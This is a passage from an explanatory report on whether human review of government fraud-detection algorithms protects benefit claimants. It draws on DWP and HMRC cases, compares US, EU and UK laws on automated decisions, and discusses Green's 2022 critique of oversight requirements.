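Reviewers see only the claims the model selected, so they can't tell whether it missed similar errors in other groups. The promise that staff will decide therefore doesn't address the concern about who is selected. The department could check by sending a random sample of claims through the same review, without telling staff which claims the model had selected, and then comparing error rates within each group. The results would be useful evidence even if the department keeps some of the model's criteria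 secret, as it says it must to prevent fraud.

An earlier DWP model shows why a count of confirmed flags is not enough. The model flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that claimants repay from later payments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department says the model identifies high-risk requests about three times as well as a control group. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. That figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were right.

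The timing of the check also matters. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the DWP used to pause claims flagged by the model while officials investigated. It stopped pausing them after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

A review can also do harm without changing a payment. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the effect of repeated reviews of her claim. One account can't show how common such harm is, but it is a reason to count the reviews themselves as a harm.

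### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions differ in which links they cover and in what an official must do before acting:

| Rule | Links covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 | Computer matches that use federal agencies' records to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover related debts, and matches between federal personnel or payroll records | Verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to reply |
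| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Links proposed by high-risk AI systems, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification, such as linking a face on camera to a name in a database | Have at least two competent people separately confirm the match |
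| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Any link that leads to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, if the decision is based solely on automated processing | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Any link that leads to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person, hear their case, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

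The American law fits the child benefit case most closely. Under it, an agency may not suspend a benefit because of a match until the agency has investigated the specific facts. For income or assets, these include the amount, when the person had it, and whether they could actually use it. The agency must also send the person its findings and wait for the reply period to end, which is 30 days if the programme doesn't set its own. An agency's data integrity board can waive the investigation for some very reliable information about benefits, but it can't waive the notice. Under such a law, HMRC could not have suspended payments with its first letter.

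The Act does not cover a state that compares only its own benefit and wage records. It also exempts research or statistical matches that cannot affect a particular person, so it would not require individual checks for a linkage like the census one.

The two-person rule in the AI Act doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national lawmakers can also drop the rule where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the main uses of biometric identification.

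In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include benefits and biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under Article 14, overseers must stay aware of automation bias. But software that only applies rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the Act, so a match like HMRC's would probably fall outside it even in an EU country.

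The GDPR and the UK Act apply to simple rule-based systems as well as AI, but their restrictions depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a travel match could also be an automated decision if staff almost always follow it. The UK Act requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful. Neither law requires evidence that reviewers catch errors or sets a minimum rate for catching them.

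A newer British power comes with a duty closer to the American one. In October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has undeclared savings or has spent too long abroad, as announced in its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. Officials must make further enquiries before they decide on entitlement, according to UKNIP's *New DWP bank checks begin for three benefits*. Card payments abroad could mislead an official much as airline bookings did, so how well this duty protects claimants depends on what officials check and whether claimants keep receiving their benefits in the meantime.

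### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that most such rules rely on an untested assumption. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. The others set stricter conditions, such as requiring that staff be able to overrule the algorithm or that their input be meaningful.

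Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these rules require. He bases this on research into how people use algorithmic advice, including their tendency to over-rely on it. His second is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for its mistakes to junior staff.

He wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only after approval. He doesn't argue for banning government algorithms or for letting them decide alone.

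Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Green himself cites Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person affected. They argue that lawmakers should state which role they want a person to play and design the system around it, so their remedy for weak oversight is a more specific rule.

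The child benefit case supports Green's claim that human involvement can give false reassurance. HMRC could say that staff had made every suspension, although those staff had little basis for deciding otherwise. Michigan's 44% error rate also counts against any rule that requires only that a person take some part.

The pilot shows that people can do useful checking when they have the right evidence. Experienced staff cleared 527 people using employment records, a task that HMRC thought required judgment. Temporary staff later did a simplified version and cleared thousands more. The first rollout did not require anyone to look at those records before stopping payments.

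Green's prediction about blame fits this case less well. An internal audit criticised HMRC for leaving major decisions to operational staff without enough scrutiny, and the National Audit Office blamed weak governance and risk management. Marks apologised publicly. The staff who opened the enquiries do not seem to have taken the blame, perhaps because journalists and MPs examined the whole process. Staff could still be blamed for a single wrong decision that nobody investigated.

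The case also shows a weakness in Green's remedy. The law already required HMRC to run a pilot, and a cross-government board reviewed the results before recommending wider use. This was only part of what Green proposes, because the board mainly examined the data sharing and the public had no vote on it. But the board's evidence came from a process that included the PAYE check. Before the final approval, HMRC had decided to drop that check and had not told the board.

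Approval can protect people only if it lapses when the agency changes the safeguards used to produce the evidence. The board has since introduced an annual check in which agencies declare such changes. But HMRC opened the 23,794 enquiries in about three months, so an annual check could have come too late for all those families.
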